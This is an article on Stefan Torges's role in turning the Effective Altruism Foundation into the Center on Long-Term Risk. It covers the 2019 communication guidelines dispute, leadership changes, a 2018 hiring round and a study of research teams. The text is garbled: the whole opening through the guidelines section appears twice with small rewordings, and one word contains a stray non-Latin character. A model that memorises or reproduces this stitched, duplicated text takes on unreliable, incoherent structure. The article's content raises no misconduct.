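# Stefan Torges and the transition from the Effective Altruism Foundation to the Center on Long-Term Risk

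## How the Effective Altruism Foundation became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and what Torges did there

Stefan Torges is a nonprofit manager who helped run the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss-German charity, and then its London successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which he left in 2023. During his time there, the organisation handed over or closed most of its projects, which ranged from community groups to animal politics, and turned to research on how advanced AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale. He was Co-Executive Director of EAF when this change began and was running CLR's operations by the time CLR became a separate charity.

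CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) describes effective altruism as a community of people and organisations who use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible. Longtermism is the idea that our actions matter mainly through their effect on the very long-run future. Someone who accepts this, and who also gives special moral weight to preventing suffering, will worry most about the worst futures. An s-risk is a risk of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. The s-risks that EAF had in mind mostly involve artificial minds that can suffer, since computers might one day run such minds in huge numbers. CLR's work therefore centres on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

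### Many projects, then one

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) began with a broad range of projects. According to its website, it built up the effective altruism community in Switzerland, Germany and Austria between 2012 and 2018, supporting student and local groups and holding conferences in Basel and Berlin. It let German, Swiss and Dutch donors claim tax relief on gifts to charities abroad. In 2016 it launched a ballot initiative on Zurich's aid budget, and in November 2019 70% of voters accepted a counterproposal that raises the budget from around $3 million to around $8 million a year. EAF also had a project on wild animal suffering, which later merged into an independent charity, and a research project on s-risks, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which was run entirely by volunteers when it began in July 2013.

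Torges first worked on two other EAF projects. Sentience Politics was a think tank that wrote policy papers and launched ballot initiatives to reduce animal suffering; it became independent in 2017. According to his entry in The Org's staff directory, he spent a year there as project manager and organised an international conference and a political campaign. Then, from December 2016 to December 2018, he ran Raising for Effective Giving, which asked professional poker players to give to effective charities. By EAF's count, it has raised over $14 million since 2014 at a cost of just over $500,000.

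EAF named Torges Co-Executive Director in 2018, alongside Jonas Vollmer, who had co-founded FRI. At the end of that year, the two announced in *Our plans for 2019* that they would transfer most of the German-speaking community building to the Centre for Effective Altruism, to a network that supports local groups, and to the groups themselves. EAF would continue fundraising for other charities, but expanding it was no longer a priority. Torges and Vollmer wanted to expand research on s-risks from AI, contact between the researchers who do it, and grants to support them. Donors could no longer earmark gifts for FRI or for Raising for Effective Giving, the poker project, with possible exceptions for large donations. Donors who wanted to support only the poker project would therefore also fund the s-risk work.

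The two directors thought they had made this change too slowly. By then they saw the best opportunities in individual scholars, research groups and fairly unknown organisations, and EAF's fundraising had never suited such recipients. They were also less sure of their direction than they appear in the plan. A year later, Vollmer admitted in EAF's plans for 2020 that the foundation had still been substantially uncertain about its strategic goals at the end of 2018.

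EAF did not end its old projects immediately. It continued the poker fundraising at its existing size and ran the tax service until late 2021, although it estimated the service's net impact at just $57,851 in a year when the service passed on about $2.5 million. The "exclusive" focus on s-risks therefore describes EAF's ambitions in 2019 better than the full range of its staff's work.

### Berlin to London

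In late 2019 EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London, with a team of six. EAF said the move would make it easier to attract and keep staff, and would put them near other researchers in London and Oxford. Torges wrote a study of successful research teams the same year, and one lesson EAF drew from it, that its researchers should sit closer together, also supported the move.

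The move to London cost money because EAF had free office space in Berlin and now had to pay salaries that covered London rents. EAF budgeted $925,000 for 12 full-time positions in 2019 and $994,000 for 7.4 in 2020, so the budget per position rose from about $77,000 to about $134,000.

EAF acknowledged making several mistakes along the way. In August 2019 it realised that it had not done enough to secure the national coordination of the German community after the handover, and it assigned staff time to the problem again. It had not foreseen how much the turn to research would change everyone's daily work and responsibilities, and it later thought it could have made the transition easier. It had also explained the relocation carelessly to some people, who concluded that nobody had thought the decision through, so EAF spent more time giving them the background.

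These are management's own accounts of its mistakes, so they probably leave some things out. The only staff figures come from a survey question on how much people enjoyed being part of the organisation. The average was 8.0 in 2019, 7.6 in 2020 and 7.7 in 2021. These scores show no sign of serious discontent, but the team was small and few people answered in 2021.

On 6 March 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced that it had renamed FRI and would stop using the EAF brand, which put all the s-risk work under one name. People, including its own staff, had found "Foundational Research Institute" confusing and grandiose for a small group, and British law restricts the word "institute". The name "Effective Altruism Foundation" dated from when the foundation coordinated the German-speaking community, and people in England could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism.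 The team considered more than 600 ideas. It deliberately left "suffering" out of the name because, in its experience, academics associate the word with direct charity or activism.

At first, only the name changed. EAF remained the legal entity, and CLR was one of its projects. A separate British charity was established on 7 July 2021, and the Swiss foundation transferred its research operations to the charity over 2021 and 2022. CLR's *Transparency* page dates the move to the end of 2021. The Swiss foundation continued to collect donations for CLR and make grants on its recommendation.

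### The communication guidelines

Torges's most contested act as co-director was helping write guidelines for how people should talk about the far future. Until 2018, longtermists who worried about human extinction and those who worried about s-risks had worked together little, even though both groups cared about AI. EAF wanted them to cooperate more. After asking others for feedback, it had already decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research. In 2019 it also worked out a pair of guidelines with Nick Beckstead, then the program officer for effective altruism at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving.

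EAF's half was for people who write about reducing suffering in the long-term future. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) argued roughly that a reader who believes the future will probably contain more bad than good might decide that human extinction would be a good thing and try to help it along. This could happen if the reader also thinks one should always maximise expected value by one's own lights, whatever common sense or other people say, and takes such ideas literally enough to act on them. EAF already argued against acting unilaterally, and it did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which is close to the core of effective altruism, so it was left with addressing the belief that the future will probably contain more bad than good.

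The four authors asked writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks without dwelling on how bad the future could be overall. They asked anyone who discussed the deeper questions to cite the best opposing arguments, even beyond what academic norms require, and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. They meant this advice to cover everything from social media to scholarly publications. They also wrote, "We do not ask you to lie or distort your views", and told people to choose honesty over cooperation where the two clashed.

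In return, Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asked writers who focus on extinction to acknowledge that the future could contain terrible suffering even if humanity survives. Beckstead also asked them to flag assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as that future lives will be good on average, and to mention ways of preventing astronomical harms where the audience was open to it. The document's endorsers included Open Philanthropy, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, MacAskill and Toby Ord.

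Neither document was public at first. On 18 July 2019, Torges sent both to Simon Knutsson, a philosophy PhD student in Stockholm and former FRI researcher. He told Knutsson that under the arrangement "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He said he expected everyone to gain, since EAF was already giving input on widely read texts such as Ord's forthcoming book. That same month, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators.

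Knutsson (2019) published a long complaint that October. He objected to the secrecy, and to an organisation asking university employees to keep quiet about a philosophical position. He objected most to the money. He wondered whether the grant served partly to silence pessimistic views, and he gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that it might not have been made without the guidelines. He also reported that Torges had asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. The paper challenged the kind of moral view Knutsson attributes to Beckstead. Knutsson said no, and Torges dropped the matter. Still, Knutsson wrote that he ascribed no malice to anyone at EAF and thought Torges was trying to help those who suffer.

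In November Knutsson asked Torges whether Open Philanthropy had attached conditions to its grant. According to Knutsson's summary (2019), Torges first replied that he could not share further information, and then that EAF was not interested in engaging on the issue. Open Philanthropy told Knutsson that it had nothing to add to its page on the grant.

EAF's own plans for 2020 give the suspicion some support. They listed the Open Philanthropy grant as an example of the increased funder interest that EAF expected the guidelines to bring, so the people involved did see the grant and the guidelines as connected. This is far from showing that anyone paid for silence, since a funder may simply feel easier about a charity that takes care not to inspire violence. Whether the grant came with a condition remains unknown, though a plain answer from Torges or Open Philanthropy would have settled the question.

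Plenty of people saw nothing wrong. In a forum thread about Knutsson's essay, *problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, one commenter called the affair "petty drama" and thought it very reasonable to discourage people from trying to end the world. A commenter on EAF's plans for 2020 raised a more careful objection. They argued that people who value happy future lives already have reason to care about futures full of suffering, so they give up little by mentioning such futures, whereas suffering-focused writers had to cite the best arguments against their own values. Vollmer answered that both documents call for honesty and attention to the other side's arguments, that most feedback had been positive, and that balanced writing would persuade more people anyway. The commenter partly agreed, granting that the arrangement might be fair even though each side was dealing with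 the other's concerns differently. Comparing the two texts, I think the asymmetry is real. Whether the arrangement was a bad bargain depends on how much one values promoting suffering-focused ethics for its own sake, compared with getting s-risks onto other people's agendas.

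## How the Effective Altruism Foundation became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and what Torges did there

Stefan Torges is a nonprofit manager who helped run the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss-German charity, and then its London successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which he left in 2023. During his time there, the organisation handed over or wound down most of its projects, which ranged from community groups to donor services, and turned to research on how advanced AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale. He was Co-Executive Director of EAF when that change began and was running CLR's operations by the time CLR became a charity in its own right.

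The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) describes effective altruism as a community of people and organisations who use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible. Longtermism is the idea that our actions matter mainly through their effect on the very long-run future; the philosopher William MacAskill directed a foundation for academic work on it from 2018 to 2024. Someone who accepts this idea and gives special moral weight to preventing suffering will worry most about the worst futures. An s-risk is a risk of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. The s-risks the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had in mind mostly involve artificial minds that can suffer, since computers might one day run such minds in huge numbers. This is one reason CLR focuses on transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world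 as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

### Many projects, then one

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) began with a broad range of projects. According to its website, it built up the effective altruism community in Switzerland, Germany and Austria between 2012 and 2018, supporting student and local groups and holding conferences in Basel and Berlin. It let German, Swiss and Dutch donors claim tax relief on gifts to charities abroad. In 2016 it launched a ballot initiative on Zurich's aid budget, and in November 2019, 70% of voters accepted a counterproposal to raise the budget from around $3 million to around $8 million a year. EAF also had a project on wild animal suffering, which later merged into an independent charity, and a research project on s-risks, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which began in July 2013 with only volunteers.

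Torges had earlier worked on two other EAF projects. The first, Sentience Politics, was a think tank that wrote policy papers and launched ballot initiatives to reduce animal suffering. It became independent in 2017. According to *Stefan Torges*, an entry in The Org's staff directory, he spent a year at Sentience Politics as project manager and organised an international conference and a political campaign. He then ran Raising for Effective Giving, which asked professional poker players to give to effective charities, from December 2016 to December 2018. By EAF's count, that project has raised over $14 million since 2014 and cost a little over $500,000.

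EAF named Torges Co-Executive Director in 2018, alongside Jonas Vollmer, who had co-founded FRI. At the end of that year, Torges and Vollmer announced in *Our plans for 2019* that they would transfer most of the German-speaking community building to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a network that supports local groups, and the groups themselves. They would continue fundraising for other charities, but expanding it was no longer a priority. Instead, they wanted to expand research on s-risks from AI, contact between the researchers, and grants to support them. Donors could no longer earmark gifts for FRI or Raising for Effective Giving, with possible exceptions for large donations, so a donor who wanted to support only the poker project would also fund the s-risk work.

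The two directors thought they had made this change too slowly. By then they saw the best opportunities in individual scholars, research groups and fairly unknown organisations, which EAF's old approach to fundraising did not suit. They were also less sure of their direction than they appeared in the plan. A year later, Vollmer acknowledged in EAF's plans for 2020 that the foundation had still been substantially uncertain about its strategic goals at the end of 2018.

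EAF also did not end its older projects immediately. It continued its poker fundraising at the existing scale and kept the tax service until late 2021, although it estimated the service's net impact at only $57,851 in a year when the service passed on about $2.5 million. The "exclusive" focus on s-risks was therefore more a statement of EAF's ambitions in 2019 than a full description of its staff's work.

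### Berlin to London

In late 2019 EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London, with a team of six. It said London would make it easier to attract and keep staff, and would put them near other researchers in London and Oxford. Torges's study of successful research teams, written the same year, also supported the move, since one lesson EAF drew from it was that its researchers should work closer together.

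Moving from Berlin to London raised costs, because EAF had free office space in Berlin and living in London is much more expensive. The budget rose from $925,000 for 12 full-time positions in 2019 to $994,000 for 7.4 in 2020, or from about $77,000 to about $134,000 per position.

EAF openly acknowledged mistakes in the transition. In August 2019 it realised it could have done more to secure national coordination of the German community after the handover, and it put resources back into the problem. It had not foreseen how much the shift to research would change everyone's daily work and responsibilities, and it thought afterwards that it could have made the change easier. It had also explained the relocation carelessly to some people, who concluded that nobody had thought the decision through.

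These are management's own accounts of its mistakes, so they may well leave some things out. The closest evidence of the staff's view is a survey question about how much people enjoyed being part of the organisation. The average was 8.0 in 2019, 7.6 in 2020 and 7.7 in 2021. These scores don't suggest widespread discontent, but the team was small and few people answered in 2021.

On 6 March 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced that it had renamed FRI and would stop using the EAF brand, which put all the s-risk work under one name. People, including its own staff, had found the name "Foundational Research Institute" confusing and too grandiose for a small group, and Britain restricts the use of the word "institute". The name "Effective Altruism Foundation" dated from when the group coordinated the German-speaking community, and in England people could easily confuse it with the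 Centre for Effective Altruism. The team considered more than 600 ideas for the new name. It deliberately left out "suffering" because, in its experience, academics associate the word with direct charity or activism.

At first, EAF remained the legal entity, and CLR was one of its projects. A separate British charity was established on 7 July 2021, and the Swiss foundation transferred its research operations to it over 2021 and 2022. (The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page gives a single date for the move, the end of 2021.) The Swiss foundation continued to collect donations for CLR and make grants on its recommendation.

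### The communication guidelines

Torges's most contested work as co-director was helping to write guidelines for how people should talk about the far future. Until 2018, longtermists who worried about human extinction and those who worried about s-risks had worked together little, even though both groups cared about AI. EAF wanted them to cooperate more. After asking others for feedback, it had already decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research. In 2019 it went further and worked out a pair of guidelines with Nick Beckstead, then the program officer for effective altruism at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving.

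EAF's half of the guidelines was for people who write about reducing suffering in the long-term future. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) argued roughly that a reader might decide human extinction would be good, and try to help cause it, if three things were true. The reader would have to believe that the future will probably contain more bad than good, think that one should always maximise expected value by one's own lights, whatever common sense or other people say, and take such ideas literally enough to act on them. EAF already argued against acting unilaterally, and it did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which is close to the core of effective altruism, so the belief about the future was the one left to address.

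The four authors asked writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks without dwelling on how bad the future could be overall. They asked anyone who wanted to discuss the deeper questions to cite some of the best opposing arguments, even beyond what academic norms require. They meant these requests to cover everything from social media to scholarly publications. They also wrote "We do not ask you to lie or distort your views", and told people to choose honesty wherever it clashed with cooperation.

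In the other half, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked writers who focus on extinction to acknowledge in return that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives. They should also flag assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as that future lives will be good on average, and, where the audience was open to it, mention ways of preventing astronomical harms. Those who endorsed the document included Open Philanthropy, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, MacAskill and Toby Ord.

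Neither document was public at first. On 18 July 2019 Torges sent both to Simon Knutsson, a philosophy PhD student in Stockholm who had been a researcher at FRI. He told Knutsson that under the arrangement "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He still expected both sides to gain, he said, since EAF was already giving input on widely read texts such as Ord's forthcoming book. That month Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant.

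Knutsson (2019) published a long complaint that October. He objected to the secrecy and to an organisation asking university employees to keep quiet about a philosophical position. He also wondered whether the grant served partly to silence pessimistic views, and he gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have been made without the guidelines. Knutsson reported that Torges had asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper already accepted by a journal. The paper challenged the kind of moral view Knutsson attributes to Beckstead. Knutsson said no, and Torges dropped the matter. Still, Knutsson did not attribute malice to anyone at EAF, and he thought Torges was trying to help those who suffer.

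In November, Knutsson asked Torges whether Open Philanthropy had attached conditions to the grant. According to Knutsson's summary (2019), Torges first replied that he could not share further information, and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Open Philanthropy told Knutsson that it had nothing to add to its page on the grant.

The suspicion has some support, because EAF itself connected the Open Philanthropy grant to the guidelines. In its plans for 2020, it cited the grant as an example of the increased interest from funders that it expected the guidelines to bring. This is far from showing that anyone paid for silence, since a funder may simply be more comfortable with a charity that takes care not to inspire violence. It remains unknown whether there was a condition.

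Many people saw nothing wrong. In a forum thread about Knutsson's essay, *problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, one commenter called the concerns "petty drama" and thought it very reasonable to discourage people from trying to end the world. A commenter on EAF's plans for 2020 raised a more careful objection. People who value happy future lives already have reason to care about futures full of suffering, so they give up little by mentioning them, whereas suffering-focused writers had to cite the best arguments against their own values. Vollmer answered that the two documents make fairly similar requests, that most feedback had been positive, and that balanced writing would persuade more people. The commenter was right about the asymmetry, as the texts show. Whether the арrangement was a bad one depends on how much one cares about spreading suffering-focused ethics as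 such, compared with getting s-risks onto other people's agendas.

EAF conceded part of the complaint. It wrote that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner, and in December 2019 it decided to make them public. It also promised to reassess the whole arrangement at the end of 2020. The reassessment slipped into 2021, when CLR talked to Open Philanthropy's staff and extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022. CLR admitted that it had not given the question the resources it wanted to.

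### Who led, and under what title

Vollmer left in June 2020 to run Effective Altruism Funds, a grantmaking project at the Centre for Effective Altruism. That December, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, which Torges wrote, that it was trying out a new person, whom it did not name, as Director and would soon finish judging the fit. A year later, CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* described a new structure that gave wide authority to a group of lead researchers and mentioned no director, so the trial presumably did not lead to a lasting appointment.

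Torges moved into operations in 2020. CLR's chief operating officer, Alfredo Parra, and a part-time operations analyst, Daniel Kestenholz, left that year, and Torges took over their work with Amrit Sidhu-Brar, a new part-time colleague. The Org, a directory, lists Torges as CLR's Director of Operations from November 2018. That cannot be right as it stands, because the CLR name came into use more than a year later and Parra held the top operations job. The date fits Torges's promotion at EAF, so the directory has probably combined two jobs under the later title. It also lists him as Co-Executive Director of Polaris Ventures, a funder where he worked alongside his CLR job from May 2021. His earlier co-directorship was at EAF. An older CLR team page lists him as its former Director of Operations.

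In that role, Torges still shared in leading CLR. CLR's audited report for July 2021 to December 2022 lists him on a senior management team with the researchers Jesse Clifton, Emery Cooper and, for a few months, Daniel Kokotajlo. Clifton led the largest research programme, while Torges led operations and community building. In CLR's review of 2023, Clifton described the earlier arrangement as joint leadership by the lead researchers and the Director of Operations. CLR ended this arrangement that year and made Clifton sole Executive Director. Torges resigned, and Sidhu-Brar succeeded him. Torges most likely left between 17 March 2023, when he was still announcing CLR's summer fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, and 3 July, when he joined the board of trustees, which is consistent with The Org's date of June.

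Clifton stepped down in January 2025, having come to doubt that anyone can tell whether work on s-risks reduces suffering on balance. Tristan Cook became Managing Director and Mia Taylor Interim Research Director; both had started out as summer fellows at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). By November 2026, according to CLR's *Team* page, Cook was Managing Director, and Taylor and Clifton sat on the board with Torges. Choosing CLR's leaders is one of the board's main jobs, so Torges has kept some say in who leads the organization.

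In February 2024 Torges took a paid role as Head of Fellowship at Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for teenagers. He is now Head of Strategic Initiatives at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. According to a notice from the Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss foundation he once co-directed went into formal liquidation on 16 December 2024, with Kestenholz, the former operations analyst, as liquidator. The Swiss foundation ceased operations in 2025.

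## The 2018 hiring round and the study of successful research teams

In 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation advertised jobs for an Operations Analyst and a Research Analyst, who would help it find grants worth making. It overhauled its application process for this round, and that November Torges published an unusually detailed account of it, including the questions, the correlations between scores and a list of things to do differently. The post won a prize on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly because another organisation could follow the process almost exactly.

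Sixty-six people applied within two weeks. Six weeks later EAF offered jobs to two of them and an extended trial to a third. The round took about 400 staff hours, or roughly 30% of three people's time while it lasted, though Torges expected a repeat to take about 250 because the design work was done. EAF had to talk two of the four people who reached the last stage into applying, so Torges advised people in doubt to apply.

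### The four stages

Applicants first sent a CV, answered 13 questions in up to 1,000 characters each, and took a test of general mental ability. EAF chose Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a 40-minute test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern, and checked with a lawyer that German law allowed its use in hiring.

Two staff members scored each answer from 0 to 5 and each CV from -1 to +1 without knowing whose it was. They marked everyone's answer to one question before going on to the next, and shuffled the candidates each time, so a strong answer to one question couldn't raise the same person's mark on the next. EAF then converted the form, CV and test results to standard scores (distances from the average, measured in standard deviations) so that it could add them up. Staff looked at the names only after choosing whom to advance. They could then add candidates but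 not remove any, and they added none.

EAF hoped that blinding applications would make the round fairer, and the gender ratio stayed roughly constant from stage to stage. But there was no comparison group, and Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism later told EAF about evidence that employers who blind applications may hire fewer women. Torges saw this as some reason to stop, but he still expected to continue.

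Candidates then took paid work tests. Operations candidates had two hours for seven tasks, and research candidates did one two-hour assignment and one without a time limit. The likely supervisor marked the tests blind, task by task, while a second person judged each submission as a whole. Sixteen people seem to have reached this stage, judging by sample sizes Torges gave later, and ten went on to the next. Each of the ten had two structured 45-minute interviews, one about EAF and one about the job.

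The last four candidates did a trial week, three of them in the Berlin office and one remotely. They worked on real projects with their potential supervisor and met every member of staff. Meanwhile, EAF called their references and asked, among other things, whether the candidate was among the top 5% of people the reference had worked with at their organization.

Torges was convinced that the ability test, work tests, trial and reference checks all belonged in the hiring process. He found the application form more useful than a cover letter but far too long, and wanted to cut it to between three and five questions. He was least impressed by the interviews, because EAF learned little from them that it didn't already know. EAF may have caused this itself, since ten of the form's questions were about past behaviour, which structured interviews usually cover.

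### How much the scores can tell

Scores on the form and the ability test correlated at .28, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Torges concluded that the two measured different things. He may be right, but unreliable measures of the same thing would also correlate weakly, and he thought the form was noisy for research candidates.

The form question that best matched the other measures asked how likely it was that a minister or head of state would mention "effective altruism" in public within five years. Answers correlated .43 with the ability test and .39 with the CV score. With 13 questions to compare, one was likely to look good by luck, though the result is appealing because the question calls for reasoning about something nobody can look up.

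The first stage was meant to identify people who would do well later. The total first-stage score correlated .57 with the work test for operations candidates but showed almost no correlation (-.06) for research candidates. Torges had hoped for better and warned that the samples were too small for firm conclusions. If seven operations and nine research candidates took the tests, the 95% confidence intervals run from about -.32 to .93 for operations and from -.70 to .63 for research, so the first stage may have worked equally well for both jobs.

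In the comments under the post, someone asked whether EAF had learned anything from the ability test that it wouldn't have learned from the rest of the application process. Torges correlated the test with an equally weighted mix of the form, CV, work tests and interviews, and got .19 for six research candidates and .79 for four operations candidates. These groups are too small to show that the test adds a lot for researchers and little for operations staff.

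The correlation of .79 is based on only four people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from -.71 to .99. For the six research candidates, the interval runs from -.73 to .87. Both intervals come from the usual method, which converts a correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1/√(*N* − 3). This method is only approximate for such small groups, but both results are compatible with a strong positive relation, no relation or a strong negative one.

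More candidates would not have solved the problem of range restriction, which arose because EAF had already removed the people with low first-stage scores. If first-stage scores correlate .50 with work-test scores among all applicants, and both follow a bell curve, the correlation falls to about .27 when only the top quarter go on to the work test, because their first-stage scores are similar.

Adding the scores together causes a further distortion. Someone with a low form score could advance only with a high score on the ability test or CV, so among those who advanced, low form scores tended to accompany high scores elsewhere. If ability matters more for the work test, form scores can then appear unrelated, or even negatively related, to work test performance. Among research candidates, the form correlated -.51 with the work test, while the ability test correlated .39. This contrast was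 part of Torges's reason for preferring the ability test, and selection may have exaggerated it.

### What readers objected to

Torges was considering moving reference checks earlier. A commenter strongly advised against this because candidates would have to ask a former boss for a favour, and early requests had put her off applying for jobs. She would call references only after deciding to make an offer. EAF replied that it would check references just before inviting candidates to a trial, when the checks could still save both sides a wasted week. Another commenter pointed out that academics routinely provide references in the first round. No reference had decided the outcome in EAF's round, which makes it harder to justify asking many more candidates for references.

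Five years later, a reader calculated that two changes Torges had floated, advertising for eight weeks instead of two and running a four-week trial, would stretch the process to at least 17 weeks. Most people with jobs would have to resign to do the trial, for what had been a 50% chance of an offer. Torges had suggested letting candidates choose between one week and four, but the reader thought those who could spare only a week would have less chance to prove themselves. I find these objections to the long trial convincing, but early advertising places little burden on applicants.

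The commenter who asked about the ability test also worried about bias and American legal restrictions. Torges answered that the best argument for the test was how much both sides learned from it for the time it took. His answer doesn't address bias, though according to the post, Raven's contains nothing that could introduce linguistic or cultural bias. That claim is too strong, since a test without words can still favor some groups.

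### What later research changes

EAF chose its hiring methods mainly on the basis of a 2016 update by the psychologist Frank Schmidt of a well-known 1998 review. The update ranked methods by their validity, meaning how well scores correlate with later job performance. Ability tests ranked highest, and interviews did well whether or not they were structured. Work tests had led the 1998 ranking but did far worse in 2016. EAF used them anyway, reasoning that people who do a job's tasks well in a test will probably do them well at work.

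Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that psychologists had considerably overestimated how well most of these methods work, because they had adjusted too much for range restriction. Researchers usually see job performance only for people who got the job, so they adjust the correlation between scores and performance upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that the size of this adjustment came from studies of applicants. About 80% of the studies being adjusted had tested existing employees, whom employers had mostly chosen by other means, so their results usually needed little adjustment.

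| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |
| Work test | .54 | .33 |
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31 |
| Conscientiousness measure | .31 | .21 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |

The estimate for ability tests has since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a corrected validity of .22. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the differences in performance, compared with 26% for the old figure of .51.

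Critics of the revision object that it leaves out the range adjustment for so many studies and ignores how complex each job is. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) still defends the tests for hiring and admissions. EAF's jobs were fairly complex, so the average for all jobs may understate how well the test could predict performance there.

Still, if EAF were designing the round today, it would have less reason to rank the ability test above the work tests, and more reason to fix its interviews than to drop them. But validity varies a lot around the averages. Structured interviews have the highest average, yet Sackett and colleagues expect their validity to be below .18 in about one setting in ten, and an interview that repeats the application form could easily be one of those cases. The evidence for EAF's decision to combine several methods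 is much stronger. Across combinations of five common methods, average validity falls only from .51 to .47 under the new figures.

The revised estimates also matter for fairness. In Sackett and colleagues' table, Black and White test-takers differ by .79 standard deviations on ability tests, .67 on work tests and .23 on structured interviews. An employer that relies heavily on ability tests will therefore tend to hire fewer Black applicants, and the lower validity estimates mean that these tests predict job performance less well than previously thought. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) argues that the debate about the trade-off between validity and diversity should now focus on other methods. These findings may not apply to EAF's applicants, but they are a reason to be careful about copying its process elsewhere.

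### What became of the two offers

When Torges wrote his post, EAF was convinced that both people it had chosen were excellent fits. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020*, which includes the organisation's review of 2019, lists hiring among that year's mistakes. EAF had made two offers, for a Research Analyst in grantmaking and an Operations Analyst. One candidate turned the offer down, and the other took the job but did not work out within the first few months.

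These are probably the same two offers. The job titles match, and at the end of 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) reported that it had filled one of the round's two positions and still planned to add a grantmaking researcher. That would fit a research candidate who declined and an operations candidate who started and soon left. But neither review states that the offers came from the 2018 round, and EAF could have tried to fill the same roles again in 2019.

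If it was the same round, EAF spent about 400 hours of careful work on it and filled neither post for long. One failed hire can't show that the method was bad, and no selection test could make a candidate accept an offer. EAF blamed its planning and thought it should have hired even more slowly and understood the roles better first, so that it could make a stronger case to more candidates. Torges's 2018 post had already recommended hiring slowly and only when absolutely necessary.

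### What successful research teams have in common

By then EAF was becoming a research organisation, and Torges wanted to know what makes such organisations succeed. In May 2019 he published a long study of "disruptive" research teams, those with an outsized effect on their field or on society. He found little academic work on such teams, so he combined two broader reviews of productive and innovative teams with seven cases of his own. He later presented the study in London as a talk, *Ingredients for building disruptive research* (2019).

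The cases were the RAND Corporation, which shaped American nuclear strategy; the Santa Fe Institute, which pioneered the study of complex systems; Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which developed much of personal computing; Bell Labs; Lockheed's aircraft designers at Skunk Works; the wartime Los Alamos Laboratory; and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Torges found them by asking people which groups had been influential and by reading books on the subject. He left out several others, including the Cavendish Laboratory and the Institute for Advanced Study, mainly because he could find too little information about how they worked internally.

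Torges concluded that the best teams hire exceptional people, give them a clear purpose and then largely leave them alone. Their leaders usually know the research well, and other staff deal with money and bureaucracy. The evidence for a shared purpose was among the strongest. In a 2009 meta-analysis of 104 studies by Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado, a shared purpose had the highest correlation with innovation of any factor (.49), followed by communication with outsiders (.48). He also thought that a team needs a plan for getting its results used, because Xerox failed to profit from most of what PARC invented.

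Other findings were less certain. He favoured teams of fewer than 15 people, though he called this a wild guess and Bell Labs and Los Alamos each had more than 3,000. He thought people should feel safe voicing unpopular ideas, yet researchers at PARC would shout "bullshit" at a colleague giving a talk. He also wanted researchers to have every resource within easy reach, but a commenter pointed out that Richard Hamming, who worked at Bell Labs, believed constraints force people to be creative.

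The study's main weakness is that all seven cases are successes. A laboratory that failed despite a stirring vision, a brilliant leader and a well-designed office would not have been included, so the cases can't show whether these things make success more likely. Torges acknowledged that he had no control group. He also noted a possible counterexample in the Institute for Advanced Study, which seemed to put brilliant people in one building without a common purpose and still produced many insights.

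The meta-analysis helps because it includes ordinary teams as well as famous ones. But it relies largely on members' descriptions of their own teams, and people may describe their goals as clearer because their work is going well. *Beginner's Charm*, a 2025 preprint, complicates the advice to recruit established stars. It links disruptive papers to teams with many beginners, especially when the beginners work with other early-career researchers or with co-authors who have produced disruptive work before.

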